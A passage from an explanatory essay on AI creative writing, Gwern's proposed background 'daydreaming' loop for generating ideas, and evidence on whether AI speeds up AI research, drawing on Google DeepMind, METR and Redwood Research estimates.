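But more effort will help only if developers can tell which stories are better. Before the fine-tuning, general readers already preferred the AI excerpts that trained writers disliked, so a company that rewarded their choices would have had no reason to change anything. The long-novel essay adds that people who rate answers tend to reward what is broadly acceptable, while a serious novel may have to take a position that some readers reject. It also says that anyone is unlikely to pay enough people to read 500,000-word drafts to the end.

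Effort and reward therefore explain the known facts about prose better than a missing ability does, but the question remains open for the plot of a whole novel. StoryScope found that AI stories had tidier plots and less moral ambiguity than human ones, which all three explanations would predict. It would be useful to train a leading model on whole novels and have experienced readers judge the results blind. If its characters still could not misunderstand one another convincingly, the student's diagnosis would look much stronger.

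### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* offers another answer to Patel's puzzle, and it could hold even if models are intelligent. Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so the model learns nothing lasting from its work. Gwern compares this to amnesia and knows of no one who produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories. A model also thinks only when someone gives it a task, whereas people's minds keep wandering, and people sometimes have an idea while thinking about something else.

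Gwern suggests imitating this with a loop that runs in the background:

1. Software picks two items at random from a large store of facts.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Good results go into the store, where later rounds can combine them with other facts.

Almost all of these pairs would be useless. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and narrowing the search to related facts might exclude the most surprising connections. Gwern guesses, using the human brain as a rough guide, that the background thinking could cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, but AI companies might, because they could train cheaper models on the ideas the loop found.

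The discoveries of 2026 did not need this loop. In most of them, a person gave a model a question to work on. Models can evidently solve famous problems without learning from experience or thinking in the background. Those abilities may still matter for noticing a question that nobody has asked, which is closer to Patel's example of the symptom and the cure.

The scheme also depends on the second model's judgment. Gwern expects recognising a good idea to be easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than inventing it. Ruthenis thought the opposite was true of language models, which seemed to have nearly everything they needed except the ability to recognise good ideas. In Ruthenis's view, this had looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5, but no one had fixed it. In mathematics, a proof checker can do much of the second model's job. For a hypothesis about a disease or the premise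 of a novel, a second model with poor judgment would fill the store with plausible but bad ideas, and later rounds would build on them.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Discoveries would shorten timelines directly if they helped companies build better AI. For example, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its system AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do some of the calculations in training Gemini, which cut total training time by about 1 percent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have no obvious use in building AI.

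Google DeepMind's later evidence about its own progress is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), covering Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), said that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and investment.

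The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements are compatible if AI now does a large share of the work without making the whole process much faster, or if the effect grew after the company collected the data for its report. Where they conflict, the report deserves more weight, because it rests on measurements and an executive has reasons to sound optimistic in an interview.

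Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount. If programming takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64 percent of the original time, so it finishes only about 1.6 times as fast. The other 60 percent of the original time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. Redwood Research's post makes a similar point about AI companies. Most of their research requires either expensive experiments or good judgment, so if AI excelled only at easily checked programming, those other needs would soon limit their progress.

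METR's estimate for Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Google DeepMind's report. The difference may be real, since the companies use different models and may have automated different parts of their research. They also measured progress differently, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes a modest effect.

The disagreement is about research taste. In spring 2026, Redwood's post estimated that AI with the research taste of top human experts was at least several years away at the current rate. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to METR's estimate in November, it typically implied that AI had matched a median researcher's taste by September. Instead of arguing over theorems or novels, researchers could test taste more directly by asking AI systems and human researchers to choose among the same proposed experiments, running all of them, and comparing whose choices gave better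 results.
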